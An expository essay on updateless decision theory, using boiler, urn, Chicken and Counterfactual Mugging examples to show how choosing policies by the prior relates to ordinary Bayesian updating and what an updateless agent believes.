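# Updating beliefs and choosing the standpoint from which options are evaluated

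## Two things that "updating" can mean

In decision theory, an updateless agent uses the probabilities it held before evidence arrived to choose a plan for responding to that evidence, and then carries out the plan. Most textbook agents instead revise their beliefs when they observe something and take the act that is best according to their revised beliefs. Wei Dai proposed the updateless approach in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, to address paradoxes in existing theories.

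To "update" can mean to change what one believes or to change the probabilities by which one weighs one's options. A textbook agent does both at once, so nobody needs separate words for them. An updateless agent keeps the weighing probabilities fixed but can still change its beliefs, as the example of a broken boiler shows. The name "updateless" has led many readers to conclude that its beliefs must stay fixed too, so that it ignores evidence or has no current beliefs at all.

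### One boiler, two ways to choose a repair

Decision theorists usually break a decision problem into states of the world, acts and outcomes, as *Decision Theory FAQ* explains. The agent picks the act, but the outcome also depends on the state, which the agent doesn't know.

Suppose a heating engineer visits a boiler that has stopped working. Either the pump or the control board has failed, but not both, and the engineer has time to replace only one. Replacing the right part saves the customer $100, and replacing the wrong one saves nothing. In the engineer's experience, the pump is the part that failed in 60 cases out of 100, so the engineer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the pump and 0.4 to the board. These are the engineer's prior probabilities, the ones an agent assigns before seeing a given body of evidence.

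The engineer also carries a tester that shows red or green, and it isn't a very good one. If the board has failed, it shows red nine times out of ten. If the pump has failed it ought to show green, but it shows red four times out of ten anyway. Over 100 boilers the engineer would expect this:

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump has failed | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Board has failed | 36 | 4 | 40 |
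| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Now the tester shows red. Conditionalization is the rule that removes the possibilities the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. Here, that means crossing out the green column. Of the 60 boilers that remain, 36 have a dead board, so the probability of a dead board is now 36/60, or 0.6. This is the engineer's posterior, the probability after the evidence. The engineer first thought the pump was more likely to be at fault and now thinks the board is. A green light would have raised the probability of a pump fault to 36/40, or 0.9.

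The engineer chooses a repair by comparing the expected utility of each act, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and here it can be measured in dollars. After a red light, a new board has an expected utility of 0.6 × $100 = $60 and a new pump has 0.4 × $100 = $40, so the engineer replaces the board.

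*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes naive applications of decision theory as working this way. The agent uses probabilities and utilities to calculate the expected utility of each act, then takes the act with the highest. But this procedure doesn't specify which probabilities to use. The engineer had both a prior and a posterior, and used the posterior because that is standard practice.

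The prior would also have worked if the engineer had used it to compare policies instead of single repairs. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two colours and two repairs there are four policies, and the engineer could have compared them before switching on the tester. Always replacing the pump is right in 60 cases out of 100, so by the prior it is worth $60. Always replacing the board is worth $40. Replacing the board on red and the pump on green is right in 36 + 36 = 72 cases, so it is worth $72. The reverse is right in only 24 + 4 = 28 cases, so it is worth $28. The $72 policy is ex ante optimal, meaning it is the best policy according to the prior, before any observation. When the light then comes up red, an engineer following this policy replaces the board.

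So both methods lead to the same repair. The $72 is 0.6 × $60 plus 0.4 × $90, the values of the best repairs after red and after green, each weighted by how often that colour comes up. The methods agree because any improvement in the response to one colour improves the total. This holds because a repair made after red works or fails regardless of what the engineer would have done after green. A decision problem with that feature is called separable.

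### The two rules

Write *o* for the observation, and *w* for a world, a complete way things might be (which part has failed, and what the tester shows). *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of that world, *P*(*w* | *o*) is its posterior probability and *U* is utility. An updateful agent evaluates acts by the posterior. It picks the act *a* that maximizes

Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*, *a*).

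An updateless agent evaluates policies by the prior. It picks the policy π that maximizes

Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, π),

and then performs π(*o*), the act that the policy assigns to the observation it has made.

Both rules use the observation *o*, but at different steps. The updateful agent conditions its beliefs on *o*, giving *P*(*w* | *o*), before it compares any options. The updateless agent compares policies using probabilities that are not conditioned on *o*, then uses *o* as the input to the policy it has chosen. Without this last step, the updateless engineer would have a good policy but wouldn't know which part to take out of the van.

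An agent that really ignored evidence would pick the single act that maximizes Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *a*), with no *o* anywhere. An engineer who did this would replace the pump whether the light was red or green, which is worth $60 by the prior. The updateless engineer's policy is worth $72 by the same prior. The prior already contains the information that the tester's result is worth acting on, so an agent that takes its policy from the prior will act on it.

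The formulas also differ in their payoff terms, and most of the interesting cases depend on this difference. The updateful rule uses *U*(*w*, *a*), while the updateless rule uses *U*(*w*, π), which lets the payoff in a world depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would have done after an observation it never made.

This makes no difference for boilers. But suppose someone flips a fair coin, shows it to an agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person making the offer can also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that compares acts one at a time can end up choosing $10, because if it suspects it would have said "$10" had the coin landed the other way, it has a reason to say "$10" now. An agent that compares whole policies sees that saying "$20" on both sides is worth $20,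 saying "$10" on both is worth $10, and giving different answers is worth nothing, so it says "$20".

Updateless decision theory went through this correction. According to the wiki entry *updateless decision theory*, version 1.0 searches over actions and version 1.1 searches over policies.

The agent in the coin game can see the coin and has no doubt about how it landed, but it still picks its answer by a calculation that covers both ways it could have landed. An agent's standpoint of evaluation is the probability distribution it uses to weigh its options, which can differ from its current beliefs, as it does here.

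### Where the misunderstanding comes from

The confusion comes partly from the word "updateless", which sounds like a description of somebody who never changes their mind. Short definitions add to it when they present choosing a policy as a replacement for updating one's beliefs. An older wording of the wiki entry can be misread in a similar way. It says that an updateless agent does what it would have committed to "without the benefit of any observations", whereas an agent following timeless decision theory, a close relative, does what it would have committed to given everything it has observed so far. The quoted phrase describes a hypothetical earlier position from which the agent compares policies, but a hurried reader can take it to describe what the agent knows now. An agent can know a great deal and still reason from that earlier position.

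A subtler source is the habit of inferring beliefs from choices. Easwaran points out that the usual justifications of expected utility theory start with an agent's preferences among acts and work back to its beliefs and utilities, the reverse of how the theory is naively applied. Someone with that habit who sees an updateless agent give weight to a possibility that its observations have ruled out will naturally infer that the agent still thinks it possible. That inference would be fair for an updateful agent, which evaluates options using the same probability distribution that represents its beliefs, but applying it to an updateless agent assumes the very point at issue, that the two distributions are the same.

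Some people who know the theory accept that an updateless agent fails to learn, and consider this a real defect. They are right that the distribution the agent uses to rank policies stays fixed whatever happens, which can lead it to choose badly if the prior was a bad one. But this objection is only about the standpoint of evaluation, and it leaves open what the agent believes about the boiler.

The best reply to the broader charge is that an updateless agent needs knowledge of the world as much as any other agent does, but uses it at a different stage. The updateful engineer first uses the red light to work out how probable each fault is, then compares repairs. The updateless engineer first compares policies, then uses the red light to find out which line of the chosen policy applies. Either engineer will make the wrong repair if they misread the light.

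Even this overstates how sharp the contrast would be in practice. No real agent can draw up a complete policy for every observation it might make, so a working updateless agent would need its knowledge from the start, if only to decide which parts of the policy are worth computing. Choosing the policy before the observation is a standard for which act is right, and an agent may arrive at that act in another way.

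### Would an updateless agent rather not know?

A more serious version of the worry is that an updateless agent, though able to learn, will often prefer not to. This version comes from arguments about how very capable AI systems would bargain with one another, but a game of Chicken between two drivers is enough to illustrate it.

The drivers speed towards each other. If one swerves and the other doesn't, the one who swerved scores −1 and the other scores +1. If both swerve, both score 0, and if neither does, they crash and score −10 each. A driver might adopt the seemingly prudent policy of watching the other car and swerving only if it keeps coming. But an opponent who knows about the policy will keep coming, and the watchful driver will score −1. A driver could instead go straight no matter what, which scares off any opponent who is paying attention but ends in a crash with any opponent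 who has resolved to do the same.

To compare the two policies by the driver's prior, let *q* be the prior probability that the opponent will drive straight on regardless, and suppose that otherwise the opponent works out the driver's policy and plays the best response to it. Watching then scores −1 in either case. Driving straight on scores +1 with probability 1 − *q* and −10 with probability *q*, so its expected score is 1 − 11*q*. This is better than watching whenever *q* is below 2/11, or about 18%. A driver who puts *q* at 5% will therefore drive straight on, for an expected score of 0.45, and two such drivers who meet will crash.

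Critics have described agents like these as afraid of information. A driver who looks at the other car, or even thinks hard about what the other driver is likely to do, might find a reason to give way, so each driver hurries to commit before learning anything. If everyone reasons this way, they race to make the least informed decision.

Defenders of updateless choice rightly reject the idea that an updateless agent needs to avoid learning things. An agent that has to cover its eyes for fear of giving way would give way if it looked, which makes it an updateful agent. The updateless driver can look. It sees the other car coming, becomes certain that the other car will not turn, and drives on, because that is what its policy assigns to the sight. It responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted in that branch of events. Information therefore cannot set it against its earlier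 plans, and it has no motive to stay ignorant. The defenders allow one exception, where somebody specifically punishes the agent for having the knowledge, and they note that whoever does the punishing should expect to suffer for it.

The critics concede nearly all of this, including that talk of fear was a caricature and that an updateless agent may decide in advance to let a later act depend on a later discovery. They now question which future acts should depend on which information. The more an agent's acts depend on what it learns about others, the better it can respond to them, but the more opportunities it gives anyone who can predict its responses to exploit it. No rule settles this trade-off for every agent, because the answer depends on the agent's prior. In the game above, a driver who puts *q* at 5% should ignore the other car and a driver who puts it at 30% should watch it, and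 each must decide before knowing which kind of opponent is coming. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that work badly together.

Others can still exploit an agent that learns everything first and decides later which parts to use, if that decision depends on what the agent has learned. If it doesn't, the agent has made an updateless choice. An agent that could foresee exactly where a fact would help and where it would hurt could write a policy that uses the fact only where it helps, but agents rarely foresee that much.

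There are many positions between these extremes, and some advocates prefer one of them. The essay *coherent care*, for example, argues for updateless decision theory against what it calls "naively updateful theories", while leaving room for some forms of updatefulness. It criticizes the usual forms of evidential decision theory, which weighs an act by what it indicates, and causal decision theory, which weighs an act by what it brings about. In these forms, the agent conditionalizes before choosing.

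Neither side of the argument about Chicken, then, needs an agent that ignores evidence. But the argument doesn't settle what an updateless agent believes once it has seen the evidence. The boiler example suggests that its beliefs could be ordinary. The updateless rule allows the engineer to look at the red light, conditionalize, and tell the customer that the board has probably failed. However, the rule doesn't obviously require this. An engineer with a card reading "red: board, green: pump" would carry out the best policy just as well without forming an opinion about the fault. It remains open whether an updateless agent can keep ordinary posteriors in every kind of case, including those where it must choose an action that looks worse given those posteriors, and whether it needs to keep them at all.

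## An urn of coloured balls: when the updateless agent reports the posterior

The simplest test of whether an updateless agent can have ordinary posteriors is a problem in which its only act is to state a probability, and *Towards a New Decision Theory* contains one. An agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn and scores higher the more accurate its predictions are. Its decision rule never conditionalizes, but the probability it reports before each draw equals the posterior.

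### Dai's algorithm

Dai describes the agent as a program with source code S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, which at some point calls S on X as a subroutine and continues with whatever S returns. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has a list of candidate programs, P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a utility function over their execution histories, the full records of how they run.

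For each possible output, the agent asks how the programs would run if S returned it. The agent usually can't work this out with certainty, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible histories. He leaves open how to build one. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function *M*(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs will have the histories E if S returns Y on input X. The agent returns the Y that maximizes

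Σ<sub>E</sub> *M*(X, Y, E) · *U*(E).

Dai points out that the agent does no explicit Bayesian updating here. When it receives X, it can ignore any program that never calls S on X, as long as that program doesn't depend on S's output in some other way. It doesn't need to set the program's probability to zero and rescale the others.

The boiler example shows why this works. Suppose there are 100 equally likely programs, of which 60 call S on "red" and 40 call it on "green". A green program runs the same way whatever S returns on "red", so it adds the same amount to the expected utility of both repairs and can't affect which is better. A new board fixes the boiler in 36 of the red programs, and a new pump fixes it in 24. With $100 for each success and a weight of 1/100 for each program, the red programs add $36 to the expected utility of the board and $24 to that of the pump. Conditionalizing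 would divide both figures by 0.6, giving the $60 and $40 that the engineer found earlier, and the board would still be better.

The condition about other kinds of dependence matters because a program that never calls S might contain another subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, or one that predicts S, as in Dai's example of a coin and a predictor. The agent's choice of output affects how such a program runs, so the agent can't ignore the program.

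In February 2010 Dai switched from choosing actions to choosing policies. The original version can fail when two copies of the agent receive different inputs and need to coordinate. Suppose the world calls S once on input 1 and once on input 2. Each copy must answer A or B, and each gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. Each copy should give the answer the other won't, but the original algorithm has no obvious way to break the symmetry between them.

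The corrected algorithm chooses a whole input-output mapping, such as "A on 1, B on 2", which settles both answers at once. Such a mapping is a policy in the sense used for the boiler. In McAllister's notation the intuition becomes *M*(*f*, E), where *f* is a mapping. The agent calculates the best mapping, *f*\*, without using the input X, and then returns *f*\*(X). McAllister adds that an agent that remembers *f*\* never has to calculate another expected utility.

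### Ten draws from the urn

The urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of colours drawn so far and reports a probability *x* that the next ball will be red. It scores log<sub>2</sub> *x* if the ball is red and log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*) if it is white. The best possible score for a draw is 0. A report of 0.5 scores −1 whichever colour comes up, and a report of 0.9 scores about −3.3 if the ball is white. The agent considers every order of the balls equally likely and wants the highest expected total over the ten draws.

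The agent's prior is a probability distribution over whole sequences of draws, so it already determines how the agent should respond to each ball. The probability of red before the first draw, 0.5, is only one number derived from that prior, and an agent that judges by its prior need not report it every time. Dai took the urn from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, where Yudkowsky makes this argument against treating the prior as a single number.

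Two agents can both assign probability 1/2 to the first ball being red, yet update in opposite directions when they see that it is. If an agent knows that the urn holds five balls of each colour, a red first ball lowers the probability that the second is red to 4/9, because four of the remaining nine balls are red. If the agent initially considers any number of red balls from zero to ten equally likely, a red first ball suggests that the urn is mostly red, and the probability rises to 2/3. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, as it would be if someone had filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for each ball, the probability that the next ball is red stays at 1/2 however many balls the agent sees.

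For the urn with five of each, the best policy is to report the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. Dai's post includes a sample run:

| Draw | Report | Ball | Total score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/10 | red | −1.00 |
| 2 | 4/9 | red | −2.17 |
| 3 | 3/8 | white | −2.85 |
| 4 | 3/7 | white | −3.66 |
| 5 | 3/6 | red | −4.66 |
| 6 | 2/5 | red | −5.98 |
| 7 | 1/4 | red | −7.98 |
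| 8 to 10 | 0 | white | −7.98 |

After the seventh draw no red balls remain, so the agent reports 0 and loses nothing more. An agent that ignored the draws and reported 0.5 every time would finish on −10.

The total of −7.98 doesn't depend on the order in which the balls came out. Five reds and five whites can come out in 252 equally likely orders. In every order, the probabilities the policy gives to the colours drawn multiply to 1/252, the prior probability of the whole sequence, so their logarithms add up to log<sub>2</sub>(1/252) = −7.98.

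### Finding 4/9 without conditionalizing

Consider the entry in the policy for the history "one red ball", and call the report there *x*. Of the 252 sequences, 56 begin with two reds and 70 begin with a red and then a white. The other 126 begin with a white, so in those the agent never uses this entry. The choice of *x* therefore contributes

(56/252) · log<sub>2</sub> *x* + (70/252) · log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*)

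to the expected total score. The derivative with respect to *x* is

(1/ln 2) · [(56/252)/*x* − (70/252)/(1 − *x*)],

which is zero when 56(1 − *x*) = 70*x*, so *x* = 56/126 = 4/9. Below this value the derivative is positive and above it negative, so this is the maximum.

The weights 56/252 and 70/252 are prior probabilities, and they add up to a half because the first ball is red in half of all sequences. Conditionalizing would double both weights, which would double the height of the curve but leave its peak in the same place. The same calculation works for two reds. 21 sequences begin with three reds and 35 begin with two reds followed by a white, which gives 21/56, or 3/8.

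For any history *h* that can occur, let *P*(*h*) be its prior probability and let *p* be the posterior probability, given *h*, that the next ball is red. The report *x* then contributes

*P*(*h*) · [*p* · log<sub>2</sub> *x* + (1 − *p*) · log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *x*)].

When *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero only at *x* = *p*. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so reporting *p* is better than reporting anything else. When one colour has run out, the best report is 0 or 1, which is again the posterior. So the policy with the highest expected score under the prior reports the posterior after every history.

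An agent could get close to this policy without any calculus. Dai suggests generating random functions from histories to predictions and computing each one's average score. After many tries, the agent will probably have found one whose reports are close to the best. The agent never calculates a posterior, but it would report a number near 4/9 for the history "one red ball".

The report matches the posterior only under some scoring rules. Suppose a report of *x* scored *x* if the next ball was red and 1 − *x* if it was white. After one red ball, the agent's expected score would be (4/9)*x* + (5/9)(1 − *x*), which falls as *x* rises, so the best report would be 0. An updateful agent would also report 0, so the two would still choose alike, but nobody could tell from the report that the posterior was 4/9.

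### The general result

The agreement between the two agents extends to every separable problem. Suppose that each world *w* leads to one observation *o*, and that the payoff in *w* depends only on *w* and on the act that the policy assigns to *o*. The prior value of a policy π is then

Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, π) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *P*(*o*) · [Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *P*(*w* | *o*) · *U*(*w*, π(*o*))].

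To get from the left side to the right, we group the worlds by observation. Within the group for *o*, we can replace *U*(*w*, π) with *U*(*w*, π(*o*)) by separability, and *P*(*w*) with *P*(*o*) · *P*(*w* | *o*) by the definition of conditional probability.

The part in square brackets is the posterior expected utility of the act π(*o*), which is what an updateful agent maximizes. Each act appears in only one bracket, so the agent can choose it without considering the others. When *P*(*o*) is positive, it scales the value of every act available after *o* equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. A policy is therefore best by the prior exactly when it assigns an act that is best by the posterior to every observation of positive probability. If two acts tie for best, both rules allow either.

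For the boiler, the wrong repair after red lowers the posterior expected utility by $20, and the wrong repair after green lowers it by $80. Weighted by how often each colour comes up, these mistakes lower the policy's value by $12 and $32, which accounts for the differences between the values of the four policies. If red lights were very rare, a bad response to red would lower the policy's value only slightly, but the updateless engineer would still have the same reason to get that response right.

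The urn differs slightly because the agent makes ten reports in each run. But the total score is the sum of the scores for each draw, and each history occurs at most once in a run. The prior value of the policy is therefore a sum with one term for each history, and the same argument applies to each term. It is less clear how the argument applies when an agent can wake more than once in the same situation, because people disagree about how often to count its answer.

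The proof also assumes that the probability of a world doesn't depend on the policy. This holds for the boiler, since the choice of repair doesn't affect which part failed, and for the urn, since the predictions don't affect the order of the balls. Dai's algorithm doesn't require this assumption, because the mathematical intuition can assign different probabilities to the same history depending on what S returns.

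The result is much older than updateless decision theory. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives essentially the same proof and credits the original version to Peter M. Brown in 1976. Brown asked which rule an agent should adopt for revising its beliefs if it will act on the revised beliefs. According to the agent's prior, no rule has a higher expected utility than conditionalization, but other rules can do equally well. For example, an engineer who became 99% sure of a board fault on seeing red would be overconfident, but would still replace the board.

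A logarithmic score removes such ties because it penalizes the overconfidence itself. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, use a scoring argument of this kind to defend conditionalization as the rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good an agent's beliefs are as beliefs.

Economists usually approach the connection through dynamic consistency, which means sticking to the plan one earlier judged best. Hanany and Klibanoff call it the primary justification for Bayesian updating when agents maximize expected utility. On this view, an agent should conditionalize because this leads it to follow its original plan. In separable problems, then, updateless choice meets the standard that economists use to defend updating.

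### When the ordinary method is enough

In *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010), a contributor to the forum where Dai published his theory, calls the ordinary, updateful method "naive decision theory". AlephNeil notes that, strictly speaking, this method covers only a single player who acts once.

It extends easily to a player who acts several times, provided the player forgets nothing and everything else in the problem happens by chance. Such a player can work backwards from the last decision. If the total payoff is also the sum of the amounts earned at each move, as in the urn example, the player can treat each decision as a separate problem.

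Suppose the engineer has to pay to use the tester. Whether it is worth the money depends on what the engineer would do after each colour, so the engineer can work out those repairs first. With the best repair after each colour, using the tester is worth $72, against $60 for replacing the pump without it, so the engineer should pay up to $12 for the test.

Comparing whole policies by the prior gives the same answer. The probability of seeing a red light now depends on the earlier decision to run the test, so the factor in front of the square brackets depends on part of the policy. But the factor is still the same for both repairs, so it can't favour either.

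AlephNeil says the method fails in two kinds of problem. In one, the player forgets things and may return to the same state of information several times without realizing it. In the other, the world contains "telepathic robots", mechanical processes that respond to the player's strategy before the player has acted on it. What the player would do in one situation can then affect what happens in another, and the payoffs no longer split into separate terms.

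AlephNeil presents updateless decision theory as the way to deal with both. The agreement result means that switching to it doesn't change the choices in any problem the ordinary method already handled correctly.

### What the best policy reveals about beliefs

In a separable problem, an observer who knows the best policy can learn something about the agent's posteriors, and how much depends on the choices the agent faces. The urn policy reveals them exactly, because the agent can report any number and the score rewards reporting the posterior. An observer who knows the boiler policy "red: board, green: pump" can infer only that a board fault is at least as likely as a pump fault after red, and at most as likely as a pump fault after green.

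A side bet, a small wager that affects nothing else, would reveal the exact posteriors. Suppose the engineer must also state the probability of a board fault, and gains or loses a few cents according to the urn's logarithmic rule. The best policy would then be to replace the board and report 0.6 after red, and to replace the pump and report 0.1 after green. The reported probabilities are the posteriors the engineer would have found by conditionalizing. The bet adds a separate term to the total, so it doesn't change the choice of repair.

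Posteriors also make the best policy easier to find. The urn has 671 possible histories that end with at least one ball still to come. Even if the agent could report only the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, there would be 11<sup>671</sup> policies to compare, a number with 699 digits. An agent that uses posteriors can find the best report for each history separately. If it waits until a history occurs, it makes only ten short calculations in a run. Its reports will be the same as if it had compared all the policies in advance.

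The result doesn't require the agent to work this way, or to keep the posteriors afterwards. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggested picturing an ideal S as a giant lookup table, written by its creator with unlimited time and computing power. For the urn, the table would have 671 lines, and the entry for "one red ball" would be 4/9. One could reasonably call that entry a belief about the next ball, since it matches the evidence and the agent acts on it. It's harder to call the entry for "red" on the engineer's card a belief, because it would be the same whether the posterior was 0.6 or 0.99.

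## A coin, a predictor and a request for $100: paying while certain of the result

With the boiler and the urn, an updateless agent never has to do anything that its posterior counts as a mistake. Vladimir Nesov described a problem in which it does, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. One day Omega turns up, explains all this and says that the coin has landed heads. (Nesov had heads and tails the other way round. The labels here follow Dai's version.)

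Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never make the offer again, so the agent can't be protecting its reputation. For readers who think every outcome of a random event happens in some branch of the universe, he adds that this coin lands the same way in practically all of them, so no other version of the agent is collecting the prize. And the agent didn't know about the game until the coin had landed heads, so it has to decide knowing the result. Had it known earlier, it could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused Omega, which would have left it no real choice.

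### Two evaluations of the same payment

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value by the prior | Value by the posterior after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays because it evaluates policies by the prior, under which the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 more than the policy of refusing. An ordinary updateful agent refuses because it uses the posterior, which gives heads a probability of 1, so paying would lose $100.

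In a follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another forum contributor asked where the two 0.5s come from, since anyone doing the calculation already knows how the coin landed. The 0.5s are the agent's prior probabilities.

Dai used the problem as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, writing it as a short program that takes the result of the toss as input and gives the agent a starting balance of $100. On heads, the program runs the agent's code, S, and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it calls a predictor to determine what S would return on heads, and adds $10,000 if that is "give $100". An agent that pays ends up with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends up with $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

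The tails run never calls S on "heads", but the agent still has to count that run because the predictor's answer depends on S. Dai doesn't assume the predictor is accurate, so the agent has to look inside it and judge how closely its answer follows S. With these stakes, it needn't follow very closely. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *r*, whether the agent pays or refuses. Paying then changes the chance of the prize on tails from 1 − *r* to *r*, so by the prior it gains 0.5 × (2*r* − 1) × $10,000 and costs 0.5 × $100. The gain exceeds the cost whenever *r* is above 50.5%.

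### The step that fails

The proof that the two rules agree in separable problems assumes that the payoff in each world depends only on what the policy assigns to the observation made there. In Nesov's problem there are two observations with one world each, and the value of a policy π is

½ · *U*(heads, π(heads)) + ½ · *U*(tails, π(heads)).

The proof fails here because its second term contains π(heads), where it needs π(tails), the agent's response to tails. The term contains π(heads) because Omega pays out on tails according to what the agent would do on heads. The rest of the proof is sound. The policy doesn't affect how the coin lands, and conditionalization works as usual, giving heads a posterior of 1.

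Conditionalizing on heads removes the second term from the comparison. Dropping the green boilers after a red light was harmless because they didn't affect which repair was better. In Nesov's problem, the dropped term is worth $5,000 if the agent pays and nothing if it refuses, while the remaining term differs by only $50 between paying and refusing. The agent's posterior is still well defined, but it isn't enough to identify the updateless choice. The agent also has to remember the probability it gave to tails and the payoffs in that case.

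*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure, but without a being like Omega or an announced prediction of the player's choice. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob wants to be accurate and is good at working out how Alice thinks.

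If Alice has a low card, showing it brings *p* down to 0 and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob's best estimate is ½, and she loses 25 cents each time. Judged by her prior, then, Alice should hide a card she sees is low, although showing it would save her 25 cents.

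### A ticket on heads

A side bet, which neither Nesov nor Dai includes, can test whether an agent that pays Omega doubts that the coin landed heads. Suppose that after the agent sees heads, a passer-by offers it a 90-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The passer-by sells tickets only after heads, and Omega ignores whether the agent buys one.

The updateless agent has to judge this offer by its prior as well. Buying the ticket gains 10 cents if the coin lands heads and changes nothing if it lands tails, since nobody is selling tickets then. So it adds 0.5 × $0.10, or 5 cents, to the value of the policy:

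| What the agent does on heads | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Pays Omega and buys the ticket | $4,950.05 |
| Pays Omega, doesn't buy the ticket | $4,950.00 |
| Refuses Omega and buys the ticket | $0.05 |
| Refuses Omega, doesn't buy the ticket | $0.00 |

A ticket priced at *c* dollars adds 0.5 × (1 − *c*), which is positive for every price below $1, so the agent will buy it for 99.9 cents, as an agent certain of heads would. If the passer-by had offered the ticket before the toss, buying it would have cost *c* on tails too, and its value would have been 0.5 − *c*. The agent, with the same prior, would then have paid at most 50 cents.

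When the coin lands heads, the agent pays Omega $100 without expecting to receive the $10,000. It wouldn't give a cent for a ticket that paid $1 if the money arrived. The payment is therefore not a bet that the coin landed tails. If it were, no single probability of heads, *h*, could explain both the payment and the purchase of the ticket for 99.9 cents. Betting $100 against $10,000 on tails makes sense only when (1 − *h*) × $10,000 exceeds *h* × $100, so *h* must be below 100/101, or about 99%. Buying the ticket for 99.9 cents makes sense only if *h* is above 99.9%.

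So paying Omega is not evidence that the agent disbelieves what it has seen. The ticket reveals the agent's posterior because it is separable, although the problem it is added to is not. The ticket can't show how the agent arrives at its answer, since an agent reading its acts off a card, like the engineer's, would do the same.

### What the weight on tails could mean

If the agent is certain of heads, the 0.5 it still attaches to tails needs some other interpretation. Dai considers four interpretations of a possible world's probability in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. If only one world is real, the probability could be a belief about which one. If all of them are real, it could be a belief about which one the agent is in. The probability could also measure how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about it.

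Dai finds something arbitrary in all four interpretations. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior has some information built into it, and it is hard to say where that information came from. He leans towards the last because people are allowed to care about things arbitrarily. His decision theory already suggested this interpretation, since the probabilities it assigns to programs are part of the agent's preferences.

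The idea works mathematically because expected utility multiplies a world's weight by the amount at stake in it. A weight of 0.5 on a world with $10,000 at stake has the same effect as a weight of 0.25 on a world with $20,000 at stake. An observer who sees only which policy the agent chooses can't tell whether the weight is a belief or a degree of concern.

In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant takes a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and says that he cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads. He means that he would rather have a dollar in those futures than in the others. Someone can care more about a world in this sense without hoping that it is the real one.

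This seems to make it impossible for anyone's beliefs to be wrong, since people can care about whatever they like. Garrabrant replies that many beliefs are derived from more basic ones, and people can make mistakes in deriving them. Someone who thinks Garrabrant's coin is fair has assumed that it behaves like other coins, and has overlooked that Garrabrant chose it for an example. On his account, the basic beliefs, such as a preference for simple explanations, still cannot be mistaken. People who think a bad prior can simply be mistaken will find that hard to accept.

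This interpretation has a modest version and a stronger one, which differ on what the agent believes after seeing heads. In the modest version, the agent still cares equally about heads and tails, but it also has ordinary beliefs, which give tails a probability of zero. A commenter on Garrabrant's post takes the much stronger view that there are no meaningful epistemic probabilities, only questions about how to bet. On this view, the agent's certainty is just the fact that whatever it buys after seeing heads can make a difference only where the coin landed heads. Both versions predict that the agent will buy the ticket, so the side bet can't show which is right.

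The agent might also pay without caring about the tails world at all. Suppose an engineer builds an agent and will keep its earnings. Before the coin lands, the engineer has good reason to want an agent that pays, and so gives it a fixed formula for scoring acts that weights each side of the coin at 0.5. The agent cares only about doing whatever scores highest, much as a strict deontologist cares about doing the right thing regardless of the results. It can regard tails as impossible and still hand over the $100, satisfied that it acted rightly.

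On this reading, the 0.5 is a constant in a formula, and the agent's beliefs can follow the evidence. But the reading fits too many agents. We could equally describe an agent that always takes the first option on the list as devoted to its own idea of rightness.

One can also reverse Dai's interpretation and treat ordinary updating as a change in what the agent cares about. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, he describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. After seeing heads, it no longer cares what its counterpart on tails would receive, so it refuses to pay Omega.

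Such an agent could go on assigning tails a probability of 0.5. Its evaluation of an act *a* after an observation *o* would be

Σ<sub>*w* in *o*</sub> *P*(*w*) · *U*(*w*, *a*),

where the sum covers only the worlds in which it observes *o*. This equals *P*(*o*) times the posterior expected utility. Provided that the agent's choice doesn't affect the probability of *o*, it ranks acts exactly as the posterior does. Refusing is therefore no better a guide to belief than paying is. An agent may refuse because it has ruled tails out, or because it has stopped caring about tails.

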